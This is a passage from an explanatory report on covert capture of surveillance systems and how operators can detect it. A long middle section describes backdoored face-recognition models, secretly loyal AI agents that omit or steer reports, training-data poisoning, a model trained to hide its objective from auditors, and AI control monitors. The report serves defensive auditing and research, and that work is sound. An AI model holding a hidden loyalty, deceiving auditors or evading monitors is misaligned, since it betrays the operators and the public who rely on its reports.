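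The software was vulnerable from 2008 to anyone who knew the d matching its Q, and somebody changed the Q in 2012. Juniper has not explained how it generated its first Q, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the matching d. Press reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had designed Dual EC to be breakable, but Juniper had not used the Q in the government's standard. There is also no public proof that the intruders read any particular customer's traffic.

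Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* cites former employees who said that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC, and that Juniper added it, despite some engineers' concerns, to please a large customer. The article attributes the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. If these accounts are right, a feature that the American military had asked for let a Chinese group read the traffic of American companies and agencies.

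### Do bans on Chinese cameras help?

Banning suppliers from particular countries is the simplest remedy, and Chinese camera makers have been the main target. A US law passed in 2018 bars federal agencies from buying surveillance cameras from Hikvision and Dahua, and from hiring contractors that use them. In November 2022 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), stopped approving the two companies' new equipment for security uses. The same month, the British government told its departments to stop installing Chinese-made cameras at sensitive sites. In June 2025 Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business. By the start of 2026 the FCC had extended its ban to new devices containing certain components from blacklisted companies, and had given itself the power to restrict models it had already approved.

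The main argument for these bans is that Chinese law can oblige companies to help the country's intelligence services. A government can exclude a supplier without first catching it misusing its access, and exclusion deals with all five channels at once. The rule on components matters because a camera sold under an American or European brand may contain Chinese parts.

Banning a supplier does not detect capture, and it moves the buyer's trust to another company that may also be compromised. Verkada and Juniper, both American, were compromised, as was Crypto AG, which benefited from Switzerland's reputation for neutrality. A ban on new purchases also leaves existing cameras in place. It would not have stopped most of the known intrusions into Chinese cameras, in which outsiders guessed passwords or used old flaws. Israel, also an outsider, reportedly captured the cameras in Tehran.

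The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation took the argument about nationality further and concluded that Switzerland could obtain secure encryption only from domestic suppliers that were demonstrably Swiss-owned. Its findings give this some support. Every check indicated that Crypto AG had sold the Swiss authorities only strong machines, and the authorities could examine and influence the designs. But another Swiss company had supplied the federal administration with insecure devices. A rule about ownership also depends on the government's ability to find out who owns a supplier, which the Swiss police could not do in 1995.

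### Can anyone check the software?

Source-code inspection can in principle detect hidden control, because inspectors read the instructions the device is supposed to follow, but Juniper's case suggests they may miss a lot. An accredited laboratory certified the software without noticing that the second generator never ran. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a fault in that part of the code also failed to find it at first. Even a perfect inspection could not have identified the new Q as hostile, because it looks like any other point on the curve. Testing the output would not have helped either, because the numbers appear random to anyone without d.

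An inspector could still have asked Juniper to show how it had chosen Q. The inspector could also have compared successive versions and asked who had changed Q. Inspection works better when the supplier has to justify such choices and the customer has its own experts. Switzerland found weaknesses in several types of encryption device and repaired them itself, helped by what its intelligence service had learned about deliberately weakened machines.

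Inspectors also need to know that the code they read is the code in the camera. Suppliers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it, or "build" it, into the file that the device runs. With a reproducible build, anyone who repeats the conversion from the same source code gets an identical file. Several independent parties can build the software and compare their results with the supplier's update. A difference means that something changed between the source code and the product.

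Reproducible builds would therefore expose an intruder who altered firmware on a build server like Verkada's. They would also expose a special update for one customer, if that customer compares its file with everyone else's and can trust the device to report what it is running. They would not have exposed the change at Juniper, because the intruder had altered the source code and every honest build would have contained the new Q. After its 2021 breach, Verkada made a similar check itself, comparing the firmware on all its customers' devices with the versions it expected, and found no tampering. Customers had to trust the company's account, whereas a reproducible build would let outsiders confirm that the expected version matched the source code.

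### Keeping the system and the keys at home

With local hosting, the customer no longer relies on the supplier's cloud for everyday use, and a single stolen account may expose fewer customers. The supplier can still have access, however. Predator's main servers were in the customers' own buildings, but Intellexa's staff could connect to at least some of them. Updates also still come from the manufacturer. The customer has to trust its own administrators more and loses the help of the cloud company's security staff, who in Verkada's case noticed the intruder on its build server.

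Local hosting lets the customer control the supplier's connection. The customer can block remote support by default, open it for an hour when something breaks, and store a record of the technician's actions on a machine the supplier cannot alter. This helps limit and detect hidden access, because a connection outside an approved hour is a warning sign.

With customer-held keys, the camera encrypts its video before sending it and only the customer has the key, so the supplier cannot read the files it stores. If Verkada's system had worked this way, the hackers could not have watched patients or prisoners through the support account alone. Customer-held keys can prevent some kinds of access but not detect them, and they depend on the supplier's software to create the keys and keep them secret. Juniper's customers generated their encryption keys on their own devices, but a person with the right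 d could often calculate them. A hostile update could also copy the key.

Encryption of this kind also conflicts with the AI features that many customers pay for. A server ordinarily cannot search for a face or a red sweater in video it cannot decrypt, so a customer that wants the supplier's cloud to do the searching has to give the supplier's computers access to the unencrypted video. Alternatively, cameras that analyse video on their own chips could do part of the work and encrypt the results, and the customer could run the search on its own computers.

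## Can the AI model itself serve a hidden party, and would an audit show it?

A city can store its own video, hold its own keys and compare every update with the published version, and still run an AI model that someone tampered with before delivery. Nobody can tell from reading a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, how it will treat a particular face. Someone tampering with a model can therefore change only how it handles one person, place or organisation and leave most of its behaviour as it was.

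### A face the system never recognises

Suppose someone wants a fugitive to walk past the cameras at a port. They could delete the fugitive from the watchlist, or get the port to use a face recognition model that gives the fugitive's face a low similarity score. The operator sees no alert in either case.

Deleting the entry is far easier, since it takes only a login or a few minutes with the memory stick that carries the list. But the officials who approved the list can find the deletion by comparing their copy with the one the system loaded. Staff at British ports also load a fresh list before each deployment, so the intruder would have to repeat the deletion every time or make it in the source database.

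A tampered model protects a fugitive while leaving the watchlist complete. It does so everywhere the model is used, including other cities that bought it, until the supplier replaces it. But tampering with a model takes much more skill than altering the watchlist, and it requires access to the model before it reaches the operator. Someone with one friend to protect would do better to bribe a clerk, but an intelligence service that wants a few of its officers to cross many borders for years might find tampering worth the effort.

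A model could also misidentify people by giving one person's face a template close to someone else's. At a port, the officers who review each alert would probably notice that the faces differ. A system that files sightings automatically has no such check, so a false sighting would go straight into an innocent person's record.

The Home Office's "Blue Watchlist" test would miss both kinds of tampering, because it uses the faces of staff, which the model recognises normally. Testing with photographs of the fugitive is better, and works if the model reacts to the face itself. Some back doors instead react to a trigger, such as an object or pattern in the picture, that switches the hidden behaviour on. The model then recognises the fugitive in the test and fails only when the trigger is in view.

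Investigators must also allow for ordinary errors, because a run of misses that looks damning for one suspect can happen by chance. If a system recognises a listed person on 80% of passes, the chance that it misses the same person five times running is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. If 10,000 listed people each walked past five times, the system would miss about three of them every time by chance. A poor photograph on the watchlist can also make one person hard to match on every pass.

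### Models that choose what to report

A detective who doubts a face match can compare the two pictures. It is harder to check an agent, a program in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as database searches. If an agent goes through a week of sightings and reports twelve of them, the detective does not know what it left out. Flock's OS Investigate, which can search without a description of the suspect, is a step toward such agents.

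Such a model could have a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition that someone deliberately put into it to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal, and give a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. They sort loyalties along two dimensions. One is how broadly the loyalty activates, from a single signal to every task the model does. The other is how freely the model acts on it, from one fixed action to whatever it judges most useful to the principal. In a surveillance system, the combinations might look like this:

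| | The action is fixed | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Activates narrowly** | A face recognition model drops the alerts for one person | An agent works normally until a case involves the principal's company, then steers the inquiry elsewhere |
| **Activates broadly** | A model leaves the principal's vehicles out of every report | An agent looks for ways to help the principal in every case it handles |

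The face recognition back door, in the top left corner, needs no intelligence and gives an auditor very few chances to see it at work. The agent in the bottom right corner could do far more harm, but it acts on its loyalty so often that somebody may notice a pattern, and it must be capable enough to judge what would help the attacker and what would look odd. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) considered simple back doors already feasible but wrote that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. They expected that to change in the near future, and models have been improving fast enough that an operator should not count on these limitations lasting.

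### A small group inside the state

The hidden party could be a president or a company's chief executive as well as a spy or criminal. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published a paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* notes that secret loyalties are one of the means the paper describes. Anyone attempting a coup has needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems secretly loyal to such a leader do more of that work, the plotters need fewer people.

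Such a group could use a surveillance system to follow opponents and to keep its own meetings out of the record. At Telecom Italia, security staff compiled the files, and some of them ended up in court. A model doing the same work would leave fewer witnesses. As in that case, an order from senior leaders would not make the work authorised.

People who study the problem also give reasons to doubt that this would be easy. Training has to produce the intended loyalty without side effects that reveal it. The model then has to hide that loyalty from overseers who can record everything it reads and writes, and often its working notes too, which a human spy's colleagues can't do. It also has to be capable enough and well placed enough to accomplish something for its principal.

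The last condition is hard to meet for a coup but much easier for a surveillance system, because a model can omit one name from its reports without planning anything. Researchers have already met the first condition for narrow loyalties, at least in the laboratory, so most of the uncertainty about this kind of capture is whether it can be concealed.

Defenders have some advantages. Only a limited number of people and states have both the motive and the means to compromise a model, so an auditor can test for loyalty to each of them by name. A principal who has compromised one supplier's model has probably not compromised its rivals' models. Defenders can also study tampered models in a laboratory and look for traces that would appear in a real case. If they catch an engineer who installed a loyalty, they can lock that engineer out permanently, though a foreign state can send another. These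 advantages shrink when the principal is the head of the organisation, because the defenders then work for the person they should be investigating.

### Has it happened?

Nobody has publicly identified a deployed surveillance system that was captured through a back door or secret loyalty in its model. The nearest known cases involve chatbots. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. The same year, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said it had not intended this. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, but it showed that a widely used model can favour one man's opinions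 without users being told.

The lack of known surveillance cases is weak evidence that none exist, because few operators check their models for tampering and the tools for doing so are new. Tampering may still be rare, because a captor who can guess a camera's password or buy a search for $200 has little reason to alter a model.

### Signatures and records of origin

The easiest check is whether the model on the operator's computer is the one the supplier released. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint from the file of weights and signs it with a private key. The operator recalculates the fingerprint from its own copy and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints will differ.

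Signing detects a model that was swapped on a server or during delivery. It does not detect tampering that happened before the supplier signed the model. Something similar happened to Juniper, which unknowingly put altered code into its own official releases. A signature also covers only the signed files. A captor could leave the model alone and raise the alert threshold, so an operator would want the settings and watchlist signed too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that a model comes with code that runs it. Ordinary malware scanners can inspect that code, but they do not reveal learned behaviour in the weights.

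To cover the period before signing, the operator needs a provenance record showing which data the developer used, which existing model it started from and who had access during training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls and tamper-proof logs for this. An outsider cannot easily confirm the record by repeating the training, as they could by rebuilding reproducible software, because training costs far more than building a program and may not produce identical weights the second time.

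Developers can also screen the training data for planted material, but an attacker needs to plant very little. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a back door into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A reviewer who reads one document in a thousand, chosen at random, has about a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250, and must then recognise it as malicious. Automatic filters can scan every document, but they check for what their designers expected.

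A police department that buys a finished model usually can't do any of this, because it never sees the training data. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, had such buyers in mind when it set up TrojAI, a programme to find back doors in models after training. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says it is impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models that AI development now depends on.

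### Testing for loyalty to a named party

If the buyer has only the finished model, the most direct test is to see whether it treats a suspected principal differently from everybody else. The auditor writes pairs of cases that are identical except for the name. In one, an agent reviews sightings and payments that suggest a certain minister is taking bribes. In the other, the official is someone of similar rank and fame who is of no interest to any plausible attacker. The auditor needs this matched control to tell favouritism from a general reluctance to accuse politicians.

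Suppose the agent raises the alarm in 80 of 100 cases about the control but in only 60 of 100 about the minister. An even-handed model would produce a gap that large in about one of every 500 tests. The gap is strong evidence if the auditor suspected this minister from the start. If the auditor tested 500 possible principals, about one would show such a gap by chance, so the auditor should repeat the test on that person with new cases before accusing anyone.

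Even if a gap persists across repeated tests, it does not show who put it there, or whether anyone did. Models pick up preferences from their training data, and Grok's focus on Musk's opinions apparently arose without anyone planning it. An operator may not need to know the cause, because an agent that treats one minister leniently is unfit for police work regardless. Investigators with access to the supplier's records can examine intent later.

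The more serious limitation is that the auditor has to test the right name under the right conditions. The online essay *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a good back door can't be found unless the defender knows what the attacker wants. One reason is that every language model is full of harmless rules that resemble back doors, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and a search would turn up an endless number of them. The other reason is that a well-made back door leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

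Kwon and colleagues accept much of this but argue that a secret loyalty has to favour somebody, so a defender who can list the likely beneficiaries has a good idea of the attacker's aim, which the essay says is missing. This seems right for surveillance systems, where the candidates are easier to guess than for a general chatbot: the supplier and its owners, the country it is based in, local politicians, the police themselves, and the biggest criminal groups in the area. Listing beneficiaries helps less with a fixed exception for one face, since an intelligence officer travelling under a false name is unlikely to be on the list.

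Kwon and colleagues also report that auditors who can only query a model from outside may miss a loyalty that researchers have installed in it.

### Audits with a known answer

An audit may find nothing because the model has no hidden behaviour or because the audit method is poor. To test the method, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025 and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated judge used in its training, even where this made its answers worse, and to deny doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, found clues in both, and identified the objective. The fourth team could only converse with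 the model and failed to identify it.

The result came from one model and four teams, so it could partly reflect luck or the skill of particular people. The game can't be repeated with the same people because they now know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and did not reveal it when asked directly. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

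The investigating agent could converse with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second AI model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool had a helper model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and gave the agent all the results.

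Tools that look inside the model did worse than this, which seems to contradict the Marks experiment. They helped on some models. One tool, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics, raised the agent's success against a hidden bias on AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. On other models, the tools distracted the agent. A tool meant to make models more honest caused them to report faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The results probably differ from the Marks experiment partly because the three successful human teams also had the training data. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the same tools.

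One of the other behaviours was close to a narrow loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by talking to the model. Another tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With that tool, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

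The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real attacker's model would resemble. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. And because every model in the collection had a hidden behavior, the success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one.

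### Scanning for back doors

A scanner checks a model for signs of tampering and can be used even when the principal is unknown. TrojAI worked on scanners for several years, first for image recognition and later for language models as well. Research teams submitted their scanners to government testers, who ran them on models the teams had never seen, some clean and some with back doors. Two methods did best in these tests.

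Weight analysis examines the numbers in a model, called weights, without running it. A detector learns the statistical differences between the weights of clean and tampered models from a collection of both, then uses them to classify new models. The method is fast and works well on small models if the defender has such a collection. In large models, the traces of a back door are too faint to stand out.

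Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. Software repeatedly adjusts an input to find a small addition that reliably changes the model's answer. If a modest pattern makes the model give every picture the same label, that pattern may be a trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, but it needs much more computing power.

The triggers that software reconstructs can be hard for people to recognise. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to reconstruct 16 triggers planted in one image model, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from the reconstructions, choosing from eight options. With a method from the TrojAI team, which came second, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised a texture of elephant skin, fewer than expected from guessing.

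Clean models also cause false alarms. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to call anything on grass a cow, and a scanner will flag grass as a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" Trojans and say attackers may be able to exploit them too. An alarm of this kind is therefore still useful to the operator, although it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

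TrojAI's detectors also tended to be specialized to the test they were built for. Methods designed for image models often failed on language models. In one round with language models, the four best detectors separated clean from tampered models perfectly. The testers then tried these detectors on 12 tampered models that had not met the criteria for the official test, and in the worst case a detector performed at about chance.

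Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) have since made progress with language models. Their scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on the fact that tampered models tend to memorise the examples used to tamper with them. It first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data and collects phrases that keep recurring. It then puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs that the phrase is controlling the answer: the model may largely ignore the question, its answers may become unusually predictable, or they may differ sharply from the ones it gives without the phrase.

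The scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose back door produced a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 whose back door made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about one in five. An agency that scans hundreds of models, nearly all of them clean, would need much stronger evidence that false alarms are rare. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that the supplier runs on its own servers. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

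Newer methods need less information to search for a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that finds phrases related to a trigger without activating the back door. For a model that misbehaved when its input included a tag containing the word "deployment", the method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, which a human auditor could use to continue the search. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in 14 out of 14 ordinary cases, all in small language models. Against an attacker who had adapted to the method, it succeeded in 0 out of 16 cases.

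The face recognition model at the port is in some ways easier to scan than the language models behind agents, because face recognition models are usually much smaller. But most image scanners are designed for models that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, and a face recognition model produces a template instead. TrojAI's experience suggests that a scanner would need substantial adaptation and testing before anyone could rely on it for face recognition.

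### A proof that some back doors cannot be found

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some back doors cannot be detected by any practical test.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first considers an auditor who can submit inputs to a model and see the answers but cannot look inside. It proves that if secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, a malicious trainer can add a back door to any classifier, and no efficient test of this kind can distinguish the tampered model from the original. The auditor cannot realistically find even one input on which the two differ. The trainer, who has a secret key, can slightly change any input to get the answer they want.

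The second theorem shows that a back door can stay hidden even from an auditor who has everything, including the weights and the training data. But it applies only to certain simple kinds of model that rely heavily on random numbers, and it assumes that some other mathematical problems are as hard as experts think. Nobody has proved that an auditor with full access must fail to find a back door in the large networks that recognise faces or run agents.

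The theorems show what an attacker could do in principle, and most of the back doors that scanners catch in experiments are cruder. Still, the first theorem shows that no number of outside tests alone can certify that a model has no back door. A government that wants more assurance than such tests can give has to demand access to the model's weights and training records.

It may also be possible to remove a back door without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes a method that runs the model on many random inputs related to the suspicious one and works out the answer from the outputs, so an input carrying a trigger never reaches the model in its original form. The proof that this works assumes that the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, and there is no obvious reason to think that face identities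 do.

The practical alternative is further training, which has no such proof. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove back doors, but that specialised training can weaken one even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. TrojAI's teams also reduced the effect of back doors this way. Reese and colleagues caution that defenders cannot be certain that no trace of a back door remains, and that removing one without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem.

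### A second opinion

An operator who is unsure whether a model has been compromised can compare its results with those of a model from an unrelated source. If a port ran two face recognition models on the same pictures, a fugitive whom one had been trained to ignore would still set off an alert from the other. The hidden party would have to compromise both models to prevent this, which is one argument for buying from several suppliers.

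A single disagreement between the models would mean little, because if each independently misses 20% of listed people, they will disagree about a third of the times a listed person passes. The warning sign is a person whom one model nearly always finds and the other almost never does. The comparison has to happen immediately, before the system deletes the templates that produced no alert. Running a second model would also subject every traveller to a second biometric check, though most are not on any list.

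The operator can give two agents the same case file and compare what they leave out. The agents must be independent, because many companies build on the same few freely available models, and products with different names can therefore share a flaw, including one planted deliberately.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, in which the operator assumes that the model may be compromised, and monitors and limits what it does while it is working. The review of latent compromise describes experiments in which simple detectors read a model's internal activity for signs that it was about to misbehave. Without knowing the trigger, they ranked a case of impending misbehaviour above a normal case more than 99% of the time. However, those models had crude back doors that researchers had installed. Such detectors also need access to the model's internals while it runs, which a police department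 renting an agent from a cloud company normally does not have.

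## How can an operator tell that a device is reporting to someone else?

During the American and Israeli bombing of Iran in early 2026, a poultry farmer in northern Israel noticed that the language setting of the camera overlooking his chicken coop had changed to Arabic. He contacted the Israel National Cyber Directorate, which found that hackers had taken over the Chinese-made camera. Its view included Israeli security activity near the Lebanese border. The directorate helped him secure the camera and point it elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* describes the incident, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation published in October 2026.

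The camera otherwise kept working, and the farmer noticed that the menu language had changed while checking on his chickens by phone, according to a Taiwanese summary of the same investigation by 吳 (2026), *養雞場攝影機監控軍隊動向？*. The intruders presumably changed the language so they could read the menus. If they hadn't, he would have had nothing to notice. Hackers broke into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, some of them near strategic sites, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026). An organisation with hundreds of cameras can't rely on every intruder to leave such a visible sign.

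### Start with a list of devices

An operator first needs to know which devices exist. A useful inventory lists each camera, recorder and server with its model, serial number, firmware version, location, network address and user accounts. The operator then compares this inventory with the devices that the network equipment detects. An unlisted device may belong to an intruder, though more often a contractor installed it and forgot about it. A listed device that no longer appears may be broken, or someone may have moved it to a connection the operator doesn't monitor.

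*Vaizdo stebėjimo kamerų pažeidžiamumo vertinimas ir praktinės rekomendacijos* (2026), published by the Lithuanian defence intelligence agency AOTD with two partner agencies, advises owners to make sure they have no abandoned cameras and to replace any that the manufacturer no longer supports. It also advises them to watch for other people's cameras on their property or pointing at it. The Dutch agencies AIVD and MIVD give the same warning about unknown cameras. A stranger's camera may send its pictures over a mobile connection and never appear on the owner's network, so somebody has to walk round the site and look for it.

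Software can help identify unlisted devices that use the network. Cameras produce distinctive traffic, and *Flow-Based Detection and Identification of Zero-Day IoT Cameras* (2025) deals with recognising camera models that are new to the software.

### Which addresses does a camera need?

A camera, unlike a laptop, needs to contact only a few addresses: the recorder, a time server, the manufacturer's update server and perhaps a cloud service. The operator can list these and have the firewall block or report connections to any other address. The list should also cover incoming connections. The 2025 warning about Russia's GRU, also published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), advises owners to let only addresses on such a list reach a camera. It also recommends an alert for unexpected connections between devices on the same network.

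An internet standard called Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) is meant to supply the list automatically. *From Source Code to Network Profile* (2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer writes a file of the connections the device needs, signs it cryptographically and publishes it. When the device joins a network, it announces where to find the file. A controller on the owner's side fetches the file, checks the signature and turns the entries into firewall rules.

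Where no such file exists, the operator can record a camera's connections for a few weeks and build a list from them. If the camera is already sending data to an intruder, the intruder's address will be on the list, so someone has to find out what each address is for. A manufacturer's file needs a similar check when the manufacturer itself is under suspicion, because the signature shows who wrote the list but not whether every entry is there for a good reason.

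### Two megabytes a day

The list matters more as cameras do more of their own analysis. An intruder who continuously copies a camera's video at 2 megabits a second adds about 21.6 gigabytes of traffic a day. If the camera normally sends one stream of that size to its recorder, the copying doubles its traffic, and anyone who looks at a traffic graph will see the jump.

If the camera reads number plates on its own chip, an intruder can take the results without the video. Ten thousand readings a day at 200 bytes each come to 2 megabytes, which is equivalent to eight seconds of video, or 1/10,800 of a full day's. The readings are probably more useful than the video to someone who wants to follow a car.

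Ordinary variation in traffic can hide a leak of that size. Compressed video consists mostly of the changes from one frame to the next, so a busy street produces more data than an empty one. The effect is strong enough that an eavesdropper can infer something about the scene from the volume of traffic even when the video is encrypted, according to *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (2019). If the camera's daily total varies by 1%, the difference is 216 megabytes, more than a hundred times the size of the stolen plate readings, so an alarm based on volume would not catch them. But the readings still have to be sent to some address, and a single connection to an unlisted one is enough to raise an alarm, however little data it carries.

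### Learning what is normal

Some intruders use addresses that are on the list, or tamper with traffic on its way to them. To detect these intruders, the operator needs a baseline of how much data each device normally sends, how often, and with what timing. Software can learn this baseline by monitoring the device's traffic.

*Kitsune* (2018) describes an early system of this kind, which researchers tested on a real network of eight surveillance cameras, each sending 1.4 to 1.8 megabits a second. For every packet of data, Kitsune calculates 115 statistics about recent traffic, over periods from a tenth of a second to a minute. Small neural networks learn to compress and then reconstruct these statistics for ordinary traffic. They reconstruct unfamiliar traffic poorly, so a large error is a sign that something has changed.

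The researchers trained Kitsune on a million packets, which took between 8 and 33 minutes on the camera network, and then attacked the cameras. Several attacks were easy to notice, such as flooding a camera with requests until it stopped working. The attack closest to covert capture was a wiretap, in which the researchers put a cheap miniature computer in the middle of a network cable so that all the traffic passed through it. This slightly altered the timing of the packets, and Kitsune detected the change better than a standard statistical method that could analyze the whole recording with no time limit.

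In one comparison, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that Kitsune wrongly flagged one normal packet in 1,000. At that rate, a camera that sends 300 packets a second, or nearly 26 million a day, would produce about 26,000 false alarms a day. An operator would have to combine many flagged packets before treating them as an incident.

Kitsune also needs the network to be clean while it is learning. If an intruder is already there, their traffic becomes part of the baseline, which is a serious problem for an operator who installs monitoring because they suspect an intrusion. The researchers suggest also running a tool that recognises known attacks and so needs no clean period.

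*Vesper* (2018) looks only for interception on a local network, by sending out test signals and analysing their echoes. Its experiments included a network of eight Sony cameras. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to just under 1%, and detection was usually immediate. The method would not help against an intruder who logs in to the camera normally and intercepts nothing.

### How often do detectors catch an intruder?

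Recent studies report high detection rates, but mostly for intruders whose activity is conspicuous. *Closing the Loop* (2026) replayed recordings of 24 two-minute attacks through a system that can automatically cut off a suspicious device. The system examined traffic in overlapping four-minute windows and flagged 115 of the 118 windows that contained an attack (97.46%). It also wrongly flagged 4 of 137 normal windows (2.92%) in a little over two hours. At that rate it would flag about 42 normal windows a day, so an operator might hesitate to let it disconnect cameras automatically. Because the attacks were recordings, the test also doesn't show how well the system would detect an intruder who changes behaviour to avoid it.

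Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested four kinds of detector on noisy and quiet attacks. They used 3.6 million flows, each a summary of one exchange between two devices, from a laboratory network of small internet-connected devices. They trained the detectors only on how the traffic behaved. The three more flexible detectors found over 99.8% of the flows from noisy flooding and scanning attacks. All four detectors found about 36% of the flows in which an attacker secretly relayed other devices' traffic, and none of those in which a compromised device sent an intruder short messages disguised as ordinary address lookups.

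Those messages are the closest match in the test to a camera leaking plate readings. The recordings contained only 1,611 of them among more than a million flows, and each looked like a normal lookup. The detectors judged every flow separately, so software that looks for a repeated pattern over hours might do better, but Roy and Minu did not test this.

They also show that a benchmark can overstate a detector's performance by including clues that would not exist in a real intrusion. When they gave the detectors device addresses, three caught 28% of the disguised messages because they had learned to recognise the one machine that the researchers had used as the attacker. When they gave one detector the time of each flow, its score on the relayed traffic rose from 36% to 99.5%, because the researchers who built the dataset had recorded different types of attack on different days.

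*BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) notes that N-BaIoT, a well-known detector, is nearly perfect on the types of device it was trained on but does not work well on others, and that Kitsune, another detector, gives more false alarms as a network's normal traffic drifts. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) is mainly about detectors' poor transfer from one network to another. Both papers concern botnets, large groups of hijacked devices used mainly for noisy attacks. A city with 500 identical cameras is better placed than most owners because it can train a detector on that one camera model and retrain it as traffic changes.

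False alarms far outnumber real alerts on a large network because nearly all traffic is legitimate. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) considers an organisation with 50,000 flows an hour. Its detector catches about 98.8% of attacks but wrongly flags 2% of normal flows, or about 1,000 an hour. If ten of the 50,000 flows come from an intruder, only about ten of the 1,010 alerts that hour will be real, and staff may stop reading alerts within days.

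The best evidence about intruders who try to stay hidden comes from a competition described in *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025). Teams that included professional security testers attacked a realistic office and industrial network and lost points whenever a monitoring tool detected them. They used 32 techniques, 11 of which no tool detected. The two open-source tools had false-positive rates above 90%, while the commercial ones raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

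The figures do not transfer directly to surveillance systems, because the test network had no surveillance cameras. The teams were also harder to detect than most real intruders, since they could see the alerts almost as they happened and adjust, which a real intruder usually can't. But the rules also prohibited tampering with the monitoring, which made detection easier. Real campaigns suggest that patience helps intruders avoid detection. According to the warning published by IC3, the GRU unit stole email from transport companies undetected for long periods by leaving long gaps between thefts, using ordinary protocols and sending the data through servers near the victim.

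### New accounts and changed settings

An operator can save an approved copy of each camera's configuration, including its accounts, viewing angle, remote-access options and the addresses to which it sends video. Software then fetches the current configuration every day and reports any difference that does not match a planned change. Most differences will have an ordinary explanation, and there should be few enough to check. This comparison could have found the Arabic menu overnight, while traffic monitoring would probably have missed a hacker who looked at the farmer's coop for a few minutes a day.

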